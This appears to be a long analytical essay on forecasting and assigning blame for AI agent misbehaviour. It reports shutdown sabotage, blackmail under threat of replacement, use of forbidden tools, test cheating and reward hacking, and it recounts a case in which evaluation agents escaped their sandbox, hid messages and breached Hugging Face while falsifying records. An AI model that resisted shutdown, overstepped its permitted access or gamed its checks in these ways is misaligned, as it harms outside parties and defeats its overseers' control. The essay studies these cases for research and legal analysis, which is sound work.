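Controlled tests show which conditions raise the rate of misbehaviour, which a forecaster would need to know. Shutdown is the best-studied case. Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish. This resembled Omohundro's example of a chess robot that refuses to be unplugged.

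Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* repeated the test with small changes to the instructions. A model complied if it immediately asked for the next problem and let the shutdown happen. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 attempts in each condition:

| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of the shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
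| Told that allowing it comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and told it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Many of the 93% that didn't comply in the first row tried to hand in their answers early or save their work, rather than commit sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time under the clearest instructions and when the task was already finished. The researchers attributed the resistance to ambiguity about which instruction took priority, and concluded that the test gives little evidence of a survival drive. Palisade's own clearer instructions had reduced the resistance without ending it, which also suggests that the wording matters a great deal.

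A commenter objected that resisting shutdown in order to finish a task is just what instrumental convergence predicts. One reply distinguished a narrow version, in which a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general one, in which training has made it protect itself whatever it is doing. The results fit the narrow version very well and give no support to the general one, because resistance stopped completely once the task was over, whereas a habit left over from training should have persisted to some degree. One sentence of instruction took the model from almost always resisting to never resisting, so a forecaster who knew only that it had maths problems to solve could not have usefully predicted the rate.

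Instructions don't always work so well. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, an AI handling a company's email learned that the company meant to replace it, or that the company's plans conflicted with its own goal. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a LessWrong post, recounts that models reasoned their way to blackmail, that the threat of replacement alone was sometimes enough to prompt it, and that explicit warnings in the prompt didn't stop them. This is better evidence for self-protection than the shutdown test, because some models resorted to blackmail without a goal conflict. But the experimenters had adjusted the scenario until it produced blackmail, so the rates they found are a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary offices.

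Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study, which found that scheming fell to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses hardly ever write prompts that do. In another study it describes, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language, but Gemini 3 Flash still disabled a mechanism for shutting down another model with which its earlier interactions had been good.

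The most systematic study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) aimed to make instrumental convergence testable. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They then varied 12 conditions independently and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. They had published their research questions and methods beforehand.

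Six of the conditions should matter to a calculating agent, such as whether it has a goal, whether that goal conflicts with people's wishes and whether anyone will review its actions. The other six should matter less or not at all, such as irrelevant filler text or the date, though they also included plain instructions about how to behave. The two groups explained the behaviour about equally well. Giving the model a goal, or putting that goal in conflict with people's wishes, raised the rate in 92% of the cases where it made a large difference. Instructions against misbehaviour lowered the rate. The first six conditions mattered no more and no less in more capable models.

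Järviniemi and colleagues came close to running the proposed test with the idle processors when they varied whether the forbidden act would achieve its purpose. This made little difference to the models' behaviour, which counts against the view that models break rules as a means to an end and fits the view that they respond to the kind of story they seem to be in. The result is not decisive, because the scenarios mentioned this condition only subtly and nobody checked whether the models had understood it. In the shutdown test, where the consequences were obvious, the models responded to them strongly.

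The study also shows how hard it is to measure a realistic rate. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers had to revise them until some appeared. They made the revisions on random combinations of conditions, which keeps the comparisons between conditions fair, but the resulting rates don't show how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

### Pressure, and models that look alike until it comes

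Pressure had a larger effect. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models tasks that either of two tools could supposedly complete. One tool was safe but always returned an error. The other was forbidden, and the instructions explained the harm it would do. As long as a model avoided the forbidden tool, it received increasingly urgent messages, up to 12 in total, about deadlines, money, its own replacement or some other source of pressure. The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool. In the last column, that tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same warnings.

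| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash misbehave at almost the same rate without pressure, but under pressure one misbehaves about six times as often as the other. A developer who tested both only without pressure and forecast the same rate for each would have been badly wrong. General ability also predicted the behaviour poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.1. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the behaviour either, because when asked, the models said in over 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the tool.

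The figures probably overstate the effect of pressure itself, because each message also gave the model up to 12 more turns in which to use the forbidden tool, after more failures of the safe one. But some models turned to the forbidden tool immediately after a message in over 90% of the cases where they used it, so the messages clearly had some effect.

Misbehaviour rose when finishing mattered more and the permitted route was closed, as it did among the agents with impossible tasks in July, which supports the view that the harm is predictable. But the objective was the same for every model, so the differences between models must come from their training. Renaming the tool also raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3% without changing any of the tool's consequences, which wouldn't happen if the model chose by consequences.

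AISI has also measured misbehaviour that nobody set out to provoke. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on tests in which models must hack a simulated system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of characters. An AI monitor read the records and flagged actions that went outside those limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 attempts each, with GPT-5.4 the highest. These are minimum figures, because the monitor misses some cases.

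More capable models did not cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI infers that the details of training, including training in good behaviour, largely determine the rate, though it didn't vary the training to check. In the worst case, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. Nobody had tuned the tasks to produce cheating, so AISI's rates are the most useful of these figures for predicting what similar models will do in similar tests. They would be a poor guide to how an AI behaves in a different kind of task, such as booking gym classes.

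### Forecasts made before the event

If training sets the rate, the people who run the training are best placed to forecast it, but they can't do so from the objective alone. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), eight models went through the same RL with the same exploitable score, and only two learned to exploit it. The researchers then took models that had not learned to exploit it, fine-tuned them on example solutions that included some cheating, and repeated the RL. These models still cheated very little when the RL began, but they learned to cheat within 100 steps, and two of them ended with cheating rates above 96%. Models learned to cheat sooner when the examples contained more cheating.

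*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used facts like these to forecast the step of a training run at which at least half of a model's attempts would be cheating. Models that cheated more at the start often did not reach that point sooner. The timing depended on the order of the training problems, the number of attempts at each, the learning rate and chance.

Their simulator leaves out the model's billions of weights. For each training problem it keeps only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, cheating or something else. It draws a batch of attempts $B_t$ from those probabilities $S_t$ and then updates them, roughly as

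$$S_{t+1} \;\propto\; A(B_t)\odot S_t + C(B_t)$$

where $A$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and $C$ adds new ones. The simulator learns $A$ and $C$ from a few real runs, including how a successful cheat on one problem makes cheating likelier on others.

Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast eight new kinds of run on a model with 4 billion. Its forecast of the typical step at which cheating took over was off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same kind were off by 23.5%, because five runs are too few to average out chance. Giving the model easy problems first made cheating take over sooner. When the researchers used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems, real training went on nearly twice as long before cheating took over.

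This result separates emergence from unpredictability, which the debate often treats as the same thing. The onset of cheating moved while the problems and the scoring stayed the same, so nobody could have derived the onset from the objective. It was emergent in the strongest sense, and Deng and colleagues still predicted it. But both models were small, and the researchers knew the ways to cheat in advance and could detect them. The simulator can't forecast a type of cheating that isn't in its categories.

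A developer with a finished model faces a different problem. A test may involve a thousand requests, while the public will send billions. If each request has a probability $p_i$ of producing some harmful behaviour, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ requests is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If the probability $p_i$ that a request produces the behaviour is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of revealing it, while a million requests will almost certainly produce it.

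In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to forecast risks beyond the requests they tested. Most of the danger comes from the few requests most likely to produce the behaviour, those with the highest $p_i$. They estimated $p_i$ for each test request, even where an ordinary answer would have been harmless, and plotted the ten highest values on a suitable scale against how rare such requests were. The points fell close to a straight line, which they extended to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases involving requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. The method also worked for choices that give a model more power. Forecasts this coarse are unsuitable for setting an insurance premium, but a developer can use them to judge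 whether to expect a behaviour once a year or every hour.

The method assumes that the public's requests resemble those in the test. That assumption fails whenever someone connects the model to new tools, rewrites its instructions or gives it a task it can't complete. In the shutdown and pressure tests, such changes could raise a rate from a few per cent to most cases or bring it back to zero. OpenAI found that its product instructions and software could cut a current model's attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold. Jones's calculations and Deng's simulator also don't allow for agents that read each other's work. The formula above multiplies the probabilities as if each request were independent, but one success was enough to bring in most of the other agents on July's message board.

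## Whether the machine meant it, and who should have foreseen it

A forecast of how often agents will break into other people's systems doesn't settle who is to blame when they do. In ethics and in law, blame depends partly on state of mind. People are most to blame for harm they meant to cause, usually less for harm they knew they would cause while pursuing something else, and less still for harm they should have foreseen but didn't. In the Model Penal Code, which has shaped American criminal law since 1962, the corresponding terms are purpose, knowledge and negligence. Recklessness, which means ignoring a known serious risk, comes between knowledge and negligence.

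The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. The agents chose to attack, but it is unclear whether they had states of mind in the relevant sense. OpenAI's staff did, but they learned of the attack only after it was over.

### Aiming at a harm

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if they aim only to save their own life. Later writers developed this into the *doctrine of double effect*, which permits a harmful act if it meets four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must not aim at the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good result, and the good result must be important enough to justify the harm.

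*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) illustrates the distinction with two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think pulling the lever is reasonable. In the second, the side track loops back to the main track just before the five people, and the trolley will stop only because it hits the man. People typically judge pulling the lever less acceptable here, although the same number of people die. If the man escaped, the rescue would still work in the first case but fail in the second.

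The doctrine doesn't excuse every side effect. An agent that damages a company to pass a test would fail the last condition, even if it never aimed at the damage.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turned the idea into a calculation. They assume an agent that assigns probabilities to the possible results of its acts and chooses the act with the highest expected utility $u$. The agent does $a$ in order to affect some set of outcomes $O$ if

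$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \;\le\; \max_{a'}\; \mathbb{E}[u \mid a',\ \text{with } O \text{ as it would be under } a]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes will do. The right side is the best the agent could manage with some other act $a'$ if it got $O$ for free. If that is at least as good as doing $a$, the agent wanted $O$ from $a$ and has no other reason to do it.

Suppose an agent taking a hard test can break into a bystander's server to learn how the scorer works. The agent values that knowledge at 10 and the effort of breaking in at −1, and it gives no weight to the bystander's losses.

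| What happens even without a break-in | Value of staying out | Value of breaking in | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 | |
| The agent gets access to the server | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| The agent gets the scoring rules | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| The owner suffers the same losses | 0 | 9 | No |

The agent would have had no reason to break in if someone had given it the rules, so access was a means of getting them. It would still have broken in if the owner were going to suffer the losses anyway, or if someone had prevented them, so the losses were a side effect.

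The calculation gives the same result for a reluctant agent as for an indifferent one. If the agent subtracted 3 for the owner's losses, breaking in would still be worth 6, and it would go ahead without intending the losses. The calculation shows what an agent is trying to achieve, but not how much it cares about anyone else.

Most of the agents in July had more than one motive, which is why the definition covers sets of outcomes. Suppose that the scoring rules are worth 6, a stolen solution is worth 5 and the effort of breaking in subtracts 2, so breaking in is worth 9. An agent that already had the rules would still break in for the solution, because staying out would be worth only 6. An agent that already had the solution would still break in for the rules. If we looked at one outcome at a time, we would conclude that the agent intended neither. But if it already had both, staying out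 would be worth 11 and it would have no reason to break in, so it intended the pair. The owner's losses still don't count as intended, because the smallest set of outcomes that removes the agent's reason to break in doesn't include them.

What an agent intends also depends on the alternatives we compare its act with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If he would otherwise have been unemployed, he intends both results. If he would otherwise have taken another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, the agents in July could already produce correct answers to their tasks. If we compare their attack on Hugging Face with giving up, they attacked to pass the test, but if we compare it with submitting those answers immediately, they attacked only to get past a check they expected.

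### Testing for intention from the outside

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a *particular* outcome. The definition requires the outcome to be among the best possible for the agent, but doesn't require that the agent can influence it. For example, a video recommendation algorithm might earn a point whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm. Under the definition, it is only when the user is asleep that the algorithm intends them to keep watching, and that is the one case it can't influence.

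Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended only if the agent believes its choice will cause it. In one of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, but is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend this death. Beliefs matter in the same way for the July attack. The agents wrongly thought a scorer would read the record of their work, so nothing they stole could have raised their scores. They still intended to gain access because they saw it as a means to higher scores, just as someone can intend to open a safe that turns out to be empty.

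Their definition also covers instrumental goals. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it would skip any of these steps if that step's result would happen anyway. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something it values.

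We usually can't inspect what an AI system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues propose a test of intent that relies only on behaviour. An experimenter makes the outcome happen regardless of what the system does, then checks whether the system acts differently. When researchers put the coin in front of the CoinRun agent, it still went to the end of the level, so it had not been going there for the coin. A version trained with coins in many places did change course. Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Its original answer was therefore partly intended to get the user help.

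The test has limits, some of which they point out. It agrees with their main definition only if the system makes the best choice in every changed situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. No language model is that consistent. Almost anything that adapts can also pass. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Changing the situation may also have effects the experimenter didn't want. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn. More probably, the extra sentence made the purpose of the request look suspicious. Similarly, an agent that suddenly receives the scoring rules might conclude that somebody is watching.

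Nobody tested in July how the agents would behave if they were given the scoring rules. One leading agent lost interest in the attack when it didn't find the hoped-for connection to the test, which is similar evidence but from a single case. A proper experiment would need the main model, which OpenAI stopped running on 25 July.

One harm to Hugging Face is harder to classify than those in the table. The company lost control of private data and credentials when the agents took them. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot discussed a group of cavers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the only exit. They blow him up with dynamite and then say that they meant only to clear the passage, not to kill him. Hardly anyone would accept this, because clearing the passage with dynamite is too close to killing him. Yet their claim passes the formal test, since they would have been just as happy if he had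 somehow survived. So would the claim that the agents intended to read Hugging Face's data but not to breach its confidentiality. The test is useful for predicting what an agent will do next, but it is too lenient as a guide to blame unless we also consider what the agent knew.

### What the agents knew

In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. By their definition, he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Their definition matches what lawyers call *direct* intent. But lawyers also recognise *indirect* intent, which covers side effects that a person knows are almost certain, so Bob's lack of direct intent doesn't excuse him.

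Early reports suggested that the agents in July had not known they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote that month that they may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, with some caution. Carreira's remark still looks right, because it concerns the agent's aim. Fortune's suggestion about cheating doesn't fit what investigators later found in the agents' written reasoning.

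Wijk and colleagues ran automated searches on 10 to 30 of the agents' records and found strong evidence that agents often recognised their own or other agents' behaviour as unintended. They found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was a proper part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra."

This knowledge rarely stopped them. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided for ethical reasons not to use a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes others that withdrew, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and some that destroyed things to stop the transfer of private data.

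The agents respected some limits that can look odd. While hundreds of agents were breaking into the company that hosted a private dataset, one agent found that it could send email from a system that others had hijacked. It considered writing to the dataset's owner to ask politely for access, and it asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the plan as *social engineering*, which means manipulating people into giving away access, and the first agent never sent the email.

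None of them told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 records and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting what was going on. Some of these agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task. Others noted there was no user to tell, but didn't look for another way to reach someone. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

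Whether such remarks show knowledge is debatable, but they do seem to have been candid. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning, and one of them raised the question of whether anyone was logging its thoughts. However, the investigators relied on another AI model to find many of the passages, and the searches for awareness covered few records. A model trained on many discussions of hacking might also write a sentence about authorisation out of habit, without the sentence affecting its choice.

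The best evidence is therefore what agents did after writing such things. When an agent gave an ethical reason for not deleting machines and then didn't delete them, the reason probably influenced its decision. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent posted the word GO and gave it six minutes. The first agent then wrote that authorisation had arrived, and continued. The second agent couldn't authorise the harm, but the first may have taken its message for a genuine instruction, in which case it misunderstood the rule rather than ignoring it. OpenAI found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them.

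Knowing that an act is out of scope is also different from knowing that it will hurt somebody. Many of the published remarks are about scope, although one agent recognised that it had found a "massive real HF security breach". Arguably, many of the agents had the information that would make a person guilty of knowingly causing harm, and some of them used it. Anthropic's models had less of that information when they entered companies' systems because, as CSIRO points out, they had been told they were in a simulation.

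### Whether to talk about goals at all

Words like "knew" and "wanted" may be wrong for a language model, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended using such words for machines on practical grounds. Someone playing a chess computer can't follow its circuits, but can often predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and thought we were entitled to take it wherever it leads to good predictions. On this view, we can talk about a machine's goals without first settling whether it has a mind.

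Others think such language misleads. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, warns against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems. Some researchers write instead that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing something. Ward and colleagues reply that the meaning of "as if" is also unclear, and offer their behavioural test to make it precise.

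The events of July partly support both sides. Anyone who assumed that the agents wanted to get past a scorer could predict that they would fake the records it read. But picturing them as human thieves would have led to the wrong prediction that they would also hide from people. They rarely tried to, and they posted their discoveries and the credentials they had found on a message board that OpenAI's staff could have read at any time. It was useful to ascribe a goal to the model, but not the rest of human psychology, including fear of being caught. The intentional stance also fails where a behaviour serves no goal, like the duplicate diary entries in the game that rewarded messages.

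Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, offers a way to talk about a machine's purposes without assuming it has a mind. Aristotle held that natural things have their ends within them, while artefacts get theirs from people. An oak grows and reproduces because it is an oak. A bed is for sleeping on because a carpenter made it for that and somebody uses it that way, but it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie treats an AI system as a complicated artefact whose ends come from its design, training and use. These ends can conflict, because a model, the product built on it and the organisation that runs the product may each have a different one.

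Fourie then uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*. If a saw is to cut wood, it must have hard teeth, even though it has no desire for them. Likewise, if an AI system is to achieve some end over a long period in a particular environment, it will need certain things, which may include access or resources. Fourie concludes that instrumental goals follow from how such a system is constituted, and that they are features for people to manage rather than malfunctions engineers can hope to remove altogether.

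Fourie also allows for accidents, in which separate chains of causes happen to meet. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market on other business and runs into someone who owes him money. OpenAI's technical report gives a similar explanation, citing "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Both readings seem partly right. An agent with an impossible task can pass only by some other means, whatever else is going on. But it was luck, from the agent's point of view, that it shared a software service with hundreds of others in the same position.

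"Necessity" is too strong for much of this behaviour, though. A saw needs hard teeth to cut, but the agents could have passed without touching Hugging Face. Gallow's distinction between what is useful and what an agent will pursue also applies here. It also doesn't follow that people can only manage instrumental goals, not remove them. In the shutdown tests, one clear instruction ended the resistance completely. Fourie could reply that the instruction changed the end people had imposed, but then changing the end can sometimes remove the problem.

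The claim that such behaviour isn't a malfunction is more convincing, because training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles and they did so in July. A saw can also cut someone's finger while working properly, which is why people expect its maker to fit a guard.

### The kind of harm and the manner

In a negligence case, a court considers what the maker should have foreseen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include this in their definition of blame, which leaves intention out. To find how blameworthy someone is for a harm after doing $a$ when they could have done $a'$, they calculate

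$$\max\big(0,\ P(\text{harm}\mid a) - P(\text{harm}\mid a')\big)\times\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N}$$

and take the highest result over all the alternatives. The first factor measures how much likelier $a$ made the harm. The second reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost much more, where $c$ is the cost of an act and a larger $N$ makes costs matter less. We don't usually blame someone for failing to give up their own life to save a stranger.

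Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes use the probabilities that a person *should* have had in mind, rather than the ones they did. For example, a driver who has drunk several beers may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, or a doctor may think a drug is safe because they were too lazy to read its warnings.

The result can differ greatly depending on whether the formula uses the probabilities people assigned or those they should have assigned. Suppose that a company can continue a risky test or stop it, and that stopping costs a tenth of $N$. If its staff think there is a 1% chance of harm to outsiders if the test continues and none if it stops, the formula gives 0.009. If they should have put the chances at 20% and 2%, it gives 0.162, 18 times as much.

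Courts have also had to decide how specifically a harm must be foreseeable. In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it, while they took a tea break. Two boys went in with one of the lamps. It fell down the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen the explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords ruled for him because the workers should have foreseen that a child might be burned by a lamp, even if not in this unlikely way.

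The rule is similar to saying that it is enough to predict the kind of harm rather than the instance. It has the same difficulty of deciding how broadly to describe the kind. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the English Court of Appeal considered an accident in which a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid and reacted chemically, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. A splash was foreseeable and would have burned him too, but the judges treated an eruption as a different kind of accident, so he lost the case.

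### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had several chances to foresee what happened. By late May, agents in training had found a way onto the internet through Artifactory, the internal service they used to install software. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the first message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory.

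The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a *port sweep*, in which a program tries many points on a network to see which respond. The responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The activity continued for another week, until the volume of traffic brought the service down on 4 July. Investigators then found an unauthorised user and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new routes to the internet and to each other.

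If the relevant kind of harm is an agent under test breaking into systems it has no right to enter, then it was foreseeable by 27 June, because it was already happening. Under the rule in *Hughes*, it wouldn't matter that nobody could have guessed how it would happen, with messages hidden in folder names, a booby-trapped dataset and about 700 attackers. OpenAI would prefer a narrower description of the harm, such as an attack on another company, because the responders in June had seen agents moving only through OpenAI's own network.

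But the team in May had seen agents on the internet, and anyone who put the two observations together had good reason to fear for outsiders. That month, agents had also used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on its site, although it isn't clear that any staff knew this before July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand why the message board mattered. This may make them less to blame, but it helps the company less, because courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work.

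Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case in which fishermen together wipe out a stock of fish. Each can say that his catch made little difference, so each gets little blame, yet as a group they could easily have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging the group as if it were one agent, but admit that dividing the blame among its members needs more research. The same approach could apply to OpenAI's teams, each of which had part of the relevant information.

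A company is negligent only if the harm was foreseeable, the company failed to take reasonable care, and that failure caused the harm. OpenAI can fairly argue that stopping one run in June would not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that began after 7 July, on a rebuilt version of Artifactory. The more serious criticism is that staff treated the June activity as a security fault to patch rather than as a warning about how the models behaved.

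Some of the evidence that OpenAI took too little care comes from OpenAI itself. Before July it used automated monitors to read the written reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The older monitors would probably have done less, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. Still, extending an existing precaution usually takes few extra resources, and the formula barely reduces blame when the alternative would have required so little.

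OpenAI published a technical report and a post summarising it on the same day. The report says only that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post says they "should have", which comes close to admitting a failure. Both mention the benefit of hindsight, a reasonable caution because an alert that looks decisive in August may have been one of many in June.

No court has ruled on any of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. *Hughes* doesn't bind American courts, although many apply a similar rule about the manner of harm. American courts are more reluctant to award damages for financial losses than for physical injuries like the burns in *Hughes*, so Hugging Face might struggle to win a negligence claim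 even if the harm was easy to foresee.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many news reports said that the agents had gone rogue. Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, replies in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. He also objects that the word gives the impression that the agents were beyond their makers' control and that the companies could have done little to prevent what happened. The title refers to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a computer nearly starts a nuclear war by playing what it takes to be a game. Desai argues that computer scientists have understood for decades how a machine with a fixed objective behaves, so developers who set no limits shouldn't be surprised when their software tries everything.

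Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides important issues. Brookings had already rejected the term for earlier cases of harm by automated systems.

The June alert supports Desai on control, since OpenAI could have intervened. His account of the cause, that nobody told the software where to stop, fits less well. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and they discussed this limit at length while looking for ways round it.

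People who defend the word "rogue" can also point out that experts were surprised. Ajeya Cotra, who evaluates such models, was wrong about the scale of the attack and about whether the agents would sacrifice their own results. OpenAI itself calls the incident evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". If "rogue" means acting outside one's orders, as it does for a soldier or an employee, it describes the July incident fairly well.

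Used in this way, the word "rogue" doesn't excuse anyone. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings, a British bank, with losses he had hidden from his employers. Newspapers called him a rogue trader, but the official inquiry also blamed the bank's managers for failing to supervise him. An opinion article in Fortune (March 2026) warned of AI systems that "go rogue and kill people" and argued that prosecutors should consider charging their developers with endangerment.

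Much of the disagreement comes from treating surprise as all or nothing. The experts were surprised by the manner of the attack, but under a rule like the one in *Hughes*, that wouldn't help a company that should have foreseen that kind of attack. "Rogue" becomes misleading when a company or a reporter uses surprise at the manner of an attack to imply that the kind of attack was also a surprise.

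### Law for agents without intentions

Many laws make liability depend on intention, which leaves a gap when software causes the harm. The main American law against hacking, for example, applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's servers, and a court can't try the agents because they aren't legal persons.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a way to close such gaps. They accept that current AI systems don't have intentions as humans do, but argue that a company shouldn't escape liability by using an agent that can't form them. They would therefore have courts judge conduct by objective standards, regardless of what anyone had in mind. A court might presume that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable results of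 its actions, or it might require a certain level of care. In practice, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would have to meet the standard.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule exists so that people aren't afraid to discuss public affairs. A chatbot has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin would compare a defamatory chatbot to a defective product instead of a careless journalist. Each company involved in making it would then have a reason to reduce the risk.

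Their approach would spare a court from having to decide whether the agents in July knew they were doing wrong. Studying machine intentions would still be useful, because a developer has to predict what its agents will do, and which precautions will work depends partly on whether an agent breaks in as a means to an end or out of habit. Supplying the scoring rules might stop the first kind of agent but not the second.

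To apply a duty of care, courts also need to know what a careful person would do. They know roughly how a careful driver behaves, but in June 2026 there was little agreement on what a careful AI developer should do about agents that leave each other notes. The alternative is strict liability, which Ayres and Balkin include among the objective standards and which the law has long applied to people who keep wild animals such as tigers. OpenAI would then have to pay for the damage however careful it had been, and the decision of 27 June would have little effect on its liability.
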